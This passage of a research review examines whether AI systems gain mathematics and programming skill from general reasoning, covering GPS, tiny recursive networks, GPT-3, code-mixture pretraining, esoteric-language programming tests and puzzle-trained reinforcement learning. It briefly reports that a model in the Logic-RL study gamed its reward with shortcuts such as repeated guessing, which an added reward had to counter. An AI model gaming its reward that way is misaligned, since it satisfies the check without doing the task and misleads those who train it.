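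The principle also allows a competent system's knowledge to come from any source. Feigenbaum's team got their system's knowledge from chemists because no program could learn chemistry for itself. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of its games and built up its knowledge of chess by playing. The principle is therefore compatible with the learning reading and conflicts mainly with the no-exposure reading.

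That conflict is less sharp in mathematics and programming than in chemistry. Someone has to observe how ketones break apart, because reasoning from a chemical formula can't reveal it. But a theorem follows from its axioms, and what a program does follows from the definition of its language. A reasoner with the definitions could in principle work out the rest, as the Logic Theorist did for some simple theorems. This can require a lot of searching, though, and knowledge is valuable in these fields partly because it stores the results of earlier searches. So GPS suggests that reasoning without knowledge in mathematics and programming takes a great deal of searching, not that it's impossible.

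### Small recursive networks

In 2025 researchers again built systems that solve hard reasoning problems with almost no general knowledge, this time by training small neural networks. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) introduced the first, HRM, which has 27 million parameters, had no pretraining, and writes no chain of thought. It learned to solve very difficult Sudoku puzzles from 1,000 examples. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 5 to 7 million parameters.

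Both networks work by repeatedly revising an answer. TRM keeps a draft answer y and a set of working numbers z, and updates them in turn from the puzzle x with a single learned function f:

z ← f(z, y + x)

y ← f(y, z)

It runs the first update several times, then the second once, and repeats the cycle. This lets a very small network do many steps of computation without outputting intermediate text.

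The results were impressive for such small models. TRM solved 87.4% of the hard Sudoku puzzles, a figure that *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) also uses for comparison. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% on it and TRM 44.6%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). HRM outscored many commercial language models of the time. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored only about 8%.

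Neither network can write a program or prove a theorem. Both take in a grid and put out a grid, so they cannot read a programming problem or write down a solution. Their inability to program therefore may not count against the claim, even though ARC-AGI is supposed to measure fluid intelligence and HRM beat language models that could program.

But there is good evidence that these networks aren't general reasoners. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that HRM, after training on 9×9 Sudoku grids, solved 63.53% of new 9×9 puzzles but none of the 4×4 ones, which are easy enough for a young child. It filled in 29% of the empty 4×4 cells correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four digits. The rule is the same at both sizes, except that the boxes are smaller in a 4×4 grid. HRM had probably learned which cells constrain each other on a 9×9 grid rather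 than the rule itself.

The ARC-AGI scores also reflect less general ability than they seem to. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, found in 2025 that HRM kept most of its score when it trained only on the example pairs from the test puzzles. The benchmark gives solvers those pairs, so training on them is allowed. But HRM needs that training before it can solve the puzzles, while a person can infer the rule just by reading the examples.

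Most of the follow-up work in 2026 is still on puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* lists several variants that change how the repeated updates work, such as one that trains the network to settle into a stable state, which is the solution. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* presents a 2-million-parameter network that treats the symbols in a puzzle as interchangeable, and evaluates it on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. The network's designers built in the fact that every digit in Sudoku plays the same role, much as Newell's team wrote facts about logic into a task environment.

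A defender of the claim can therefore reasonably reply that HRM and TRM were not general enough. The 4×4 test involves no mathematics or code, so it supports this reply independently of the networks' failure to program. But the test also means that a high score on hard puzzles is poor evidence of general reasoning, whichever side cites it. Language models trained on puzzles allow a fairer experiment because they can at least read a programming problem.

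## GPT-3 and programming learned from general text

GPS and the small puzzle networks reasoned with almost no knowledge. OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. It pretrained the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and gave it no problem-solving method. GPT-3 had no other training, but it could still do short arithmetic and write simple programs, so it is a natural place to look for evidence that AI systems can gain these abilities without targeted training.

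### Arithmetic

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. The prompt included some solved examples, a method called few-shot prompting that doesn't change the model's parameters. An answer counted only if it was exactly right.

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
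|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of short expressions such as 9 × (7 + 5). The last score is oddly low, given that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right. One likely reason is that it had to answer without first writing down that 7 + 5 is 12.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized sums from the web, the researchers searched its training data for the three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, "a + b =" and "a plus b", so it would have missed tables and sums set out in columns. But there are a million possible pairs of numbers below 1,000, and most of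 those sums probably weren't in the training data in any form.

GPT-3 probably did addition with something between the general rule a child learns and a table of memorized sums. This worked well for short, common numbers and broke down on long ones. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that their accuracy at arithmetic is highly correlated with how often the numbers appear in text. Someone who knows the rule for addition doesn't find a sum harder because its numbers are rare. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a later and much smaller model, had not learned general rules for addition either.

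OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on artificial tasks that it was unlikely to have met in training, so success on them would be some evidence that it could learn new skills from the prompt. One task was to recover a word that had random punctuation or spaces inserted between its letters. GPT-3 got about 8% right with no examples and 66.9% with 100 examples in the prompt. It could therefore pick up some new skills very quickly, but it never learned to reverse the letters of a word, however many examples the prompt contained.

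### What training on code added

GPT-3 wrote its simple programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. Chen and colleagues called this ability rudimentary but exciting, and it led them to train Codex. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | Parameters | Code in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
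| GPT-3 family | 12 billion | Whatever the general text contained | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 8% of a general text collection | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of a general text collection | 11.4% |
| Codex | 300 million | 159 GB of Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 159 GB of Python | 28.8% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | The same, plus correct standalone functions | 37.7% |

The most informative comparison is between the model in the first row and GPT-J, which was half the size but was trained on The Pile, a text collection that deliberately included code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues also gave the models 100 attempts at each problem. The GPT models still scored near zero, while GPT-Neo reached 21.3%, so the GPT models weren't just unreliable at problems they could sometimes solve.

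Codex gained much more from its training on code. A version with 300 million parameters was about as good at programming as GPT-J, which was twenty times larger. If GPT-3 is an example of a model learning to program without anyone planning it, it learned only a little, and targeted training soon produced better programming models.

The score of zero on HumanEval may slightly understate GPT-3's programming ability, because it comes from a 12-billion-parameter version. The full model was far better at arithmetic than the 13-billion-parameter version, and it might have solved a few HumanEval problems too.

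GPT-3 was weak at programming, but not at everything. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the full model scored 65.2% on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, compared with an average of 57% for applicants. Such questions are a poor measure of general reasoning because they depend heavily on vocabulary. But the result suggests that a model can match people at one kind of verbal reasoning while barely being able to program.

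Chen and colleagues also compared models trained on code from scratch with models that started from GPT. They expected earlier training on English to help a model learn Python, because HumanEval describes its problems in English. The models that started from GPT learned faster but, to the researchers' surprise, ended up no better. The researchers suggested that the code dataset was so large that the head start stopped mattering. The faster learning is roughly what the learning reading predicts. The result also suggests that earlier training matters most when there is little new data to learn from.

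The gap between GPT-3 and its smaller versions bears on a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit addition and subtraction right only half the time, and every other arithmetic task less than 10% of the time. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are *emergent*, meaning that small models lack them, large models have them, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴, so a steady improvement in p from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the score from 13% to 66%. Codex's pass rates on programming problems rose smoothly with model size,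 even though each program was scored as all-or-nothing. Schaeffer's argument only partly removes the worry about unplanned abilities, because only developers who measure individual digits would notice their gradual improvement, and users need the whole answer or a program that runs.

### How code and mathematics enter general text

GPT-3 could learn some programming because web tutorials and forum posts often contain code. Removing the obvious sources of code may not leave a text-only dataset. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) used C4, a collection of web pages whose makers had tried to filter out code, and warn in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that a relatively small amount probably remains. Programs also contain ordinary English in their comments.

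General text collections contain mathematical writing as well as stray calculations. SlimPajama, another public collection, includes Wikipedia and scientific papers from arXiv. The Pile also contains a large set of mathematics exercises that DeepMind produced for testing neural networks. A model trained on The Pile has therefore been trained on something close to mathematics lessons, even if its developer thinks of the data as general text.

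Developers have also been deliberately adding more code. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, report that code made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. Some earlier models, such as Google's PaLM, had code in their data although their developers did not explicitly intend them to write it. Whether a model was trained specifically to program is therefore a matter of degree. A developer may include code because it seems to improve the model in general, and also make it better at programming as a side effect.

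Models are now far better than GPT-3 at both arithmetic and programming. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3, scored 100% on simple addition and subtraction without any fine-tuning for arithmetic. In programming, Sharma and Chopra (2026) found in *EsoLang-Bench* that the best models solved every one of 80 algorithmic problems in both Python and JavaScript. These scores can't settle whether the skills would emerge without targeted training, though, because developers have included so much code in pretraining and devoted so much post-training to programming.

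### Changing the amount of code

Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-J can't isolate the effect of code, since the models also differ in other ways. Some researchers have instead trained nearly identical models on different mixtures of code and text.

Petty and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on text from C4 and code from GitHub, repeating each run from five random starting points. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and raised the share of code from 0% to 90%, so more code meant less text. In the other, they trained every model on the same 132 billion tokens of text and added varying amounts of code, up to half of the data. This kept the effect of adding code separate from the effect of removing text.

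Training on more code made the models better at multiple-choice arithmetic. The researchers fitted a line to the results, whose slope is the predicted change in accuracy from no code to all code. When code replaced text, the slope was between 6 and 14 percentage points, depending on the number of digits, though accuracy in these runs peaked at 40–50% code and tended to fall after that. When code was added to the text, the slope rose from 17 points for one-digit problems to 40 for five-digit ones. Code never exceeded half of the data in those runs, so the gain within the tested range was about half the slope. Those models also trained for up to twice as long, which may explain part of the gain.

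Code also helped models turn English sentences into logical formulas. On the harder examples in a simplified version of that task, the slope was about 15 points. The share of formulas with balanced brackets hardly changed, which counts against Petty and colleagues' suspicion that practice with code had only taught the models to close their brackets. The models had apparently become better at working out how the parts of a sentence fit together.

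Code made the models worse at other tasks, such as answering general knowledge questions and understanding implied meanings, and much worse at rewriting active sentences in the passive. Across a wide range of tasks that excluded programming, code increased the differences between tasks and raised the upper quartile of the effects, but it had no statistically significant effect on the average. If code strengthened general reasoning, we would expect a broader improvement, but the gains were mostly on tasks with formal answers, which resemble code.

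Aryabumi and colleagues measured programming as well, with models of 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They took SlimPajama's 627 billion tokens and removed GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which cut it by a fifth. They then compared four ways of training on 400 billion tokens:

| First half of training | Second half | Reasoning in English, relative to text only |
|---|---|---|
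| Text | Text | – |
| Half code, half text | Half code, half text | +3.2% |
| Half code, half text | Text with 10% code | +8.2% |
| Code | Text with 10% code | +8.8% |

These are relative gains for the 470-million-parameter models, so an 8.8% improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 54. The reasoning tests included answering questions and completing sentences, so code helped reasoning in English, but not greatly. The model that moved from a half-and-half mixture to text also improved by 4.1% on general knowledge. That conflicts with Petty's results, perhaps because this model finished its training mostly on text.

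The effect on programming was much larger, with the best variant scoring about twelve times as high as the text-only model. In a separate series, the researchers trained six models on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% code. Programming performance rose roughly linearly with the share of code, but reasoning and knowledge performance was best at intermediate shares.

The models that were best at reasoning were not the best at programming. The model trained on an even mix of code and text scored 54.5% higher on programming than the one trained first on code and then on text, although the second model was better at reasoning in English. Both were trained on roughly 200 billion tokens of code, counting web markup such as HTML. Later training on text seems to have reduced programming ability while preserving the benefit to reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that programming ability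 simply follows from general reasoning, at least in models of this size. The pattern was the same at 2.8 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* reports that cost kept the team from testing very large models, but that the team expects the findings to hold there.

Both experiments mainly test whether code improves reasoning, which is the reverse of the claim. They support Yudkowsky's idea that different fields share subproblems, since practice in one field changed performance in another. But the effects were modest and sometimes negative, and nothing improved programming nearly as much as code did.

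### Abstract procedures before text

A better test of the claim would give a model practice at reasoning first and then measure how much code it needs. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Procedural Pretraining*. Before training a model on any text, they trained it on short sequences of meaningless symbols generated by simple algorithms. In one exercise, the model copies a random list without its duplicates. In others, it sorts a list, merges two lists or produces correctly nested brackets.

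The researchers began with tiny two-layer networks to see what networks learn from each exercise. One test was to find a particular item in a long list of labelled items. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy on this test from about 10% to 98%. When the researchers shuffled the symbols in the training sequences, the benefits disappeared, so the networks had evidently learned something from the structure of the sequences.

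The researchers then moved to larger models and ordinary data. Before this stage, they replaced each model's token representations with new, random ones, so no vocabulary carried over from the exercises. For comparison, they trained identical models that skipped the exercises. The models trained on the exercises predicted the next token equally well with 55% as much English, 67% as much code, or 86% as much mathematics. The exercises added very little training data. For code, they added 2.1 million tokens, about 0.2% of the comparison model's training data.

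The warm-up also helped a 124-million-parameter model write programs. After training on code, the model could solve some problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, whereas without the warm-up it solved none, even in 80 attempts. That is a small achievement by current standards, but the two versions differed only in a trivial amount of training on symbols.

This experiment supports the learning interpretation better than any other language model experiment in this section. Training on material without code reduced the amount of code a model needed by a third. But the model still needed the rest, and it could not have written any Python before training on code.

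It is also unclear whether the warm-up taught general reasoning. Programmers write functions to remove duplicates and sort lists, so the exercises were arguably a little like programming already. English benefited most and mathematics least, which is surprising if the models had learned to reason. This may be because the mathematics data consisted of computer-generated exercises, which may already teach much of what the warm-up does. More practice didn't always help, which resembles Scherer's finding about longer programming courses.

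Jiang and colleagues found the benefit in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on up to about 10 billion tokens. A large commercial model is trained on thousands of times as much text, much of it containing lists, brackets and sequences. It may learn the same skills from that text anyway, just as Codex eventually lost the advantage of starting from GPT.

### Programming in languages that models have barely seen

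All current frontier models have been trained on code, so the nearest thing to a test of the no-exposure reading on strong models is to have them program in a language that hardly anyone uses. Some of these languages are *esoteric*, meaning that people designed them as jokes or puzzles rather than for practical work. A model that has learned general principles of programming should be able to read the manual and write programs in such a language. The test is imperfect because the models have still seen a great deal of ordinary code.

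In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) used two of these languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. Brainfuck has only eight single-character commands, which do things like move along a row of memory cells or add 1 to the current cell. A Befunge program is a grid of characters, and execution can move through it in any of four directions. Both languages are Turing-complete, so any algorithm that can be written in Python can also be written in either of them.

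Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, received the full rules of the programming languages Brainfuck and Befunge and up to ten explained examples. The tasks, such as sorting five items or calculating a factorial, were easy for them in Python. On average, they got 12% right in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. The Befunge average came almost entirely from printing two-letter words, which the models did correctly 72–100% of the time after ten examples. No model produced a correct factorial program, and only one had any success with Fibonacci numbers, scoring 2%.

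In Brainfuck, o1 did far better than the other models, printing two-letter words correctly 65.5% of the time. Han and colleagues think its reinforcement learning probably helped. But o1 sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time, and in Befunge it did no better than GPT-4o, which had no such training for reasoning. Han's team blames pretraining, arguing that predicting the next token encourages a model to tie its reasoning to familiar ways of writing things. They propose training models to reason by reinforcement learning from the start.

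Sharma and Chopra ran a larger test in 2026, with five languages and 80 problems in each. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and put each language's documentation in the prompt. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six of its tests. The table shows the best score any model achieved in each language and the number of GitHub projects labeled with that language.

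| Language | How a program works | GitHub projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary text commands | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands acting on memory cells | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | Dialogue in a play | 11 | 2.5% |

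The best result, 11.2%, is 9 problems out of 80. The models solved problems in the esoteric languages only from the easiest of four groups, which includes adding two numbers and counting characters. They could write a Caesar cipher in Python but never in Befunge.

Giving the models more help made little difference. Showing them three solved examples raised the average score by 0.8 percentage points, an effect that chance could explain. Allowing eight attempts instead of one helped slightly. Running each program, showing the model what had gone wrong and letting it try again, up to five times, helped most.

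Sharma and Chopra also looked at how GPT-5.4's programs failed. In Brainfuck and Befunge, most of its code was valid, but much of that code did the wrong thing. It often used a suitable algorithm but moved to the wrong memory cell or sent the program in the wrong direction. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its attempts weren't valid programs. In Whitespace, for instance, the models often wrote visible characters, which the researchers' interpreter rejected.

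Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores largely to a lack of training data, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Befunge has fewer GitHub projects than Whitespace and far fewer than Brainfuck, yet the models did best in it. Some of the languages are also more awkward to use than others, and all are much more awkward than Python. A good human programmer would struggle to find the longest increasing sequence in a list using only Brainfuck's eight commands, and would want to run the program more than five times.

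Models do better in less unusual languages. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study by Wang and colleagues in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy in Pyth, a compact relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. As with MoonBit, the models could reuse what they had learned about ordinary programming languages.

These results count against a strong version of the claim, in which a capable reasoner needs only a language's rules to program in it. The models already had suitable algorithms and the manual, but they usually couldn't combine the two. Newer models may do considerably better, since the newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4. Researchers could separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty by inventing a language that is as convenient as Python but works differently, and giving the same manual to models and human programmers.

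## Training on puzzles and testing on mathematics and programming

Researchers can't remove the mathematics and code already in a language model's training, but they can control what they train it on next. If they train it further on logic puzzles alone and it improves at mathematics or programming, the gain must come from something the puzzles share with those subjects or from a side effect of the training. This is about as direct a test as current models allow of the claim that general reasoning brings these abilities with it. The results so far are fairly encouraging for mathematics and much less so for programming.

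### Knights, knaves and other puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says Bob is a knave, and Bob says they are both knaves. If Ann were lying, Bob would be a knight, but a knight can't call himself a knave. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. A computer can generate thousands of these puzzles, add islanders to make them harder, and check every answer.

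The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model that could already follow instructions. They trained it by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders. They used a second reward to make the model write out its reasoning before answering, because it had found shortcuts such as guessing repeatedly. Its accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight islanders, which were not in the training data, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%.

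The model also got better at mathematics. Its accuracy rose by 125% on the AIME, a difficult American school competition, and by 38% on the AMC, the easier competition that leads to it. These are relative gains, so 125% could mean a rise from 4% to 9%.

Xie and colleagues think the model learned abstract ways of solving problems. Words like "verify" became more common in its reasoning, and answers containing that word earned higher rewards, though answers containing "recheck" earned lower ones. But the average answer also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000. The model may simply have learned to work for longer before answering, which tends to help with hard mathematics. The two explanations overlap, since checking one's work takes time, but working for longer requires no new reasoning skill.

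In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, magic squares, and knights and knaves. They also rewarded correct intermediate steps, and moved on to harder puzzles once the model mastered easier ones. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 44.51% to 48.17%. The paper reports this rise of 3.66 percentage points as an 8.22% gain, which is again a relative figure.

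Even that average is less solid than it looks, because it gives every test equal weight and the whole gain came from three small ones:

| Test | Before | After all seven puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Gaokao 2024 | 32.97 | 47.25 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.50 | 55.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.33 | 20.00 |
| MATH | 66.34 | 67.26 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.59 | 31.85 |
| GSM8K | 92.34 | 91.58 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.47 | 24.26 |

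The AIME has 30 problems, so the gain there was two problems. Of the other four tests, the model did slightly better on one and slightly worse on three.

Wong and colleagues also sorted the problems by difficulty. Accuracy rose most on problems of medium difficulty and stayed flat or fell slightly on the easiest and hardest. They argue that easy problems mostly need arithmetic or recall, the hardest need specialised tricks, and medium ones benefit from the step-by-step elimination that puzzles teach. This explanation is plausible and, if correct, would limit how much puzzle training could improve a model's mathematics. Accuracy also fell slightly in applied and computational mathematics, the category closest to programming, whichever puzzle the model had trained on.

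In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained models with worked examples instead of rewards. A program generated 100,000 exercises in formal deduction, filled them with randomly chosen facts so that knowledge of the world would not help, and added irrelevant statements to distract the model. The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models on the exercises. Scores rose by up to 30 points on tests of logic and by up to 10 points on tests of mathematics and programming, though typical gains were smaller. This is one of the few results in which training on pure logic clearly seems to have helped with programming.

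### Four puzzles and olympiad mathematics

The most careful of these experiments is Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a fully open model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. They then trained it on four puzzles:

- **Bridges**, in which the player connects islands with the right number of bridges.
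- **Pattern**, in which the player shades squares to match clues about each row and column.
- **Undead**, in which the player places monsters in a grid of mirrors so that the right number are visible from each edge.
- **Galaxies**, in which the player divides a grid into symmetrical regions.

The starting model solved none of these puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had almost no correct answers to strengthen. The researchers therefore began with supervised fine-tuning. They had DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model, write solutions and kept only the correct ones. The fine-tuned model solved 22.5% to 45% of new puzzles, depending on the type.

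They then ran reinforcement learning twice, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time. In the first run, they rewarded correct and partly correct grids. In the second, they also gave a bonus for unusual solutions. The last two rows of the table therefore show separate runs, not successive stages of training.

| Model | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
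|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After fine-tuning on puzzle solutions | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Or reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

OlymMATH-Hard is a set of 100 olympiad-level problems. With 32 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved 16 and the best puzzle-trained model solved 36, although the researchers had added no mathematics at any stage.

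The model was still very unreliable, however. Out of 3,200 attempts, the fine-tuned model got 86 right, and the models from the two reinforcement learning runs got 91 and 104. Reinforcement learning hardly increased the number of correct attempts but spread them over more problems. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in models trained directly on mathematics and code.

On the AIME, most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, which more than doubled the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning added only 2 to 4 points.

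### Checking, guessing and turning back

To find out what had changed, Maniparambil and colleagues divided the model's chains of thought into passages of 80 to 250 tokens and sorted them into nine kinds, such as planning, computing, checking, hypothesising (trying out a tentative idea) and backtracking (abandoning one). Two language models labelled 35,000 passages, and the researchers trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the rest.

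On OlymMATH-Hard, the starting model's attempts averaged about three passages, with almost no hypothesising or backtracking. After fine-tuning on puzzles, they averaged about 20 passages, including four checks and two hypotheses. The model had learned to work this way on puzzles and applied it to mathematics.

Ordinary reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to stick with one approach. It computed nearly twice as often, and its longest run of setting up, computing and checking grew from 3.2 passages to 6.6, while hypothesising fell by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model had become good at choosing the right approach to a puzzle, so training rewarded it for persisting. Persisting is less useful in hard mathematics, where the first approach often fails.

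They designed the bonus to counteract this. For each correct solution, they measured how surprising the fine-tuned model would have found it, by averaging −log p over its 100 least expected tokens, where p is the probability that model gave to each token. The reward was then

reward = puzzle score + 0.1 × z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the solution was more surprising than the average correct solution to the same puzzle, limited to between −2 and 2. Wrong solutions got no bonus, so the model couldn't benefit from writing strange nonsense. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level and hypothesising to about 60% of it.

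One OlymMATH problem is to find the minimum of a complicated expression in x, y and z. In one attempt, the model without the bonus derived a lower bound of 480, found that the expression couldn't reach it, and gave 480 as the answer anyway. The model with the bonus first assumed that x, y and z were equal and got 784. It then dropped that assumption to check whether unequal values gave a smaller result, and found the true minimum of 241 + 44√30, or about 482.

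This example makes the explanation look stronger than it is. The model with the bonus was the only one to solve 16 of the problems, which it did in 24 successful attempts. Only three of those attempts contained the hypothesising and backtracking that the researchers were looking for, though this pattern was about eight times as common in successful attempts as in failed ones.

The other main example of a newly solved problem is weaker still. The problem asks for the angle between two lines in a regular tetrahedron. Both models calculated the same obtuse angle, and the model with the bonus got the answer right only by later switching to the acute angle, which is the correct convention. Part of its justification for switching was that two edges of a regular tetrahedron meet at about 54.7°, when they meet at 60°.

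### Limits of the OLMo experiment

The starting model already knew a lot of mathematics from pretraining and instruction tuning. Maniparambil and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, so that any gain would come from better searching and checking rather than new mathematical knowledge. The experiment therefore can't support the no-exposure reading. It also isn't a clean test of the no-targeted-training reading, because the model's original developers had trained it on mathematics.

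The worked solutions are another indirect source of exposure. They contained no mathematics problems, but the model that wrote them had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If that model learned to check its work by doing algebra, its puzzle solutions could pass on the habit. This matters most for the first stage, which produced nearly all of the gain on the easier tests.

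That stage also taught the model to write much more. Three passages of at most 250 tokens total at most 750 tokens, which is very little for an olympiad problem. To separate the effect of the puzzles from that of longer reasoning, researchers could fine-tune the same model on equally long answers to unrelated questions, such as legal or historical ones.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that the best model solved 29 problems that the starting model couldn't and failed on 5 that it could, a net gain of 24, but the rise from 16 to 36 is only 20. If 29 of the final 36 were new, the starting model must have solved 12 problems rather than 16. The counts for the two reinforcement learning runs do add up (20 problems solved by both, 16 only with the bonus and 9 only without), so the inconsistency probably concerns the starting model. Another table lists no correct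 attempts for that model, which can't be right if it solved 16 problems. The researchers may have scored it differently in different places.

The main result still holds, because a net gain of either 20 or 24 problems out of 100 is too large to be chance. The benefit of the bonus is much less certain. If the bonus made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would still occur about 23% of the time. The researchers also used mathematics scores to choose which version of the bonus model to report, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

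### Puzzles and programming

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested programming, which Maniparambil and colleagues did not. Li's team used two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a base model and one tuned to follow instructions. They trained each model on knights and knaves, on logic grid puzzles (in which clues determine, say, who lives in which house), or on a mixture of the two. The programming scores below are averages of HumanEval and MBPP.

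| Puzzles in training | Base model: MATH500 | Base model: programming | Instruction-tuned: MATH500 | Instruction-tuned: programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.40 | 67.46 | 69.00 | 72.87 |
| Knights and knaves | 68.40 | 56.09 | 73.20 | 68.60 |
| Logic grids | 69.00 | 68.00 | 69.40 | 67.25 |
| Both | 67.60 | 71.35 | 72.40 | 71.25 |

(The paper prints 62.60 instead of 68.60 for programming in the second row, but its scores on the two tests average 68.60.)

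Mathematics improved in all six cases, though by only 0.4 points in one. Programming got worse in four, barely changed in one, and improved by 3.9 points in the last, a gain that could easily be chance on tests of this size.

The largest fall, of 11 points, probably isn't a real loss of programming ability. Li and colleagues retested that model with differently worded prompts. It scored 51.8% on MBPP with the usual prompt, 64.4% with a second and 3% with a third, compared with 64.8% before the puzzle training. So the model could apparently still write the programs, but its score had come to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that the fixed format of the puzzles partly caused this, and that mixing two kinds of puzzle reduced the problem.

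Some of the base model's 12-point gain on MATH500 may have come from learning to present answers properly rather than reasoning better. Before training, the model often failed to follow instructions. In one number game, for example, it ignored the rule that it had to use each number exactly once. The instruction-tuned model, which could already present answers properly, gained at most 4.2 points.

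Li and colleagues also trained the base model on puzzles and programming exercises together. Training on programming alone raised its programming score to 73.95, and adding the puzzles raised it to 74.88. A difference of less than one point is no evidence that the puzzles helped the model learn to program.

Chess requires planning ahead, so it might seem a better candidate. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) taught the game to Qwen3-8B, a later Alibaba model. They fine-tuned it on discussions of chess and on moves from games between language models, then used reinforcement learning with a chess engine evaluating its moves. The model went from playing worse than a random player to being the best non-reasoning model in their tournament, as long as it received a list of legal moves.

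| Test | Before | After chess training |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (logic grids) | 25.90 | 48.00 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.61 | 19.30 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.19 | 25.19 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 41.32 | 39.82 |
| CruxEval (predicting what code does) | 73.25 | 72.25 |

Liu and colleagues describe their chess model as having improved at programming, but their table doesn't support this. Their LiveCodeBench score did rise from 28.24% to 30.53% when they added chess to a training mixture of mathematics and programming exercises. Those percentages fit a test of 131 problems, so the gain was apparently three problems.

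This experiment is unusually informative because the logic grids provide a separate measure of reasoning, which a fair test needs. The model became much better at solving these grids, which involve neither chess nor code, but its programming ability did not change. Solving logic grids is still a narrow skill, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small, so this is only moderate evidence against the claim.

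It is unclear why puzzles should help with mathematics but not programming. One possible reason is that puzzles and competition problems both end in a short answer, which a model can reach through a messy argument, whereas a program has to be exactly right throughout, and practising puzzles does not teach the details of Python. Morishita's positive result may also reflect the team's training procedure, which discourages large changes to a model's parameters and so may have preserved programming skills that reinforcement learning on puzzles disturbed.

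### Was the mathematics already there?

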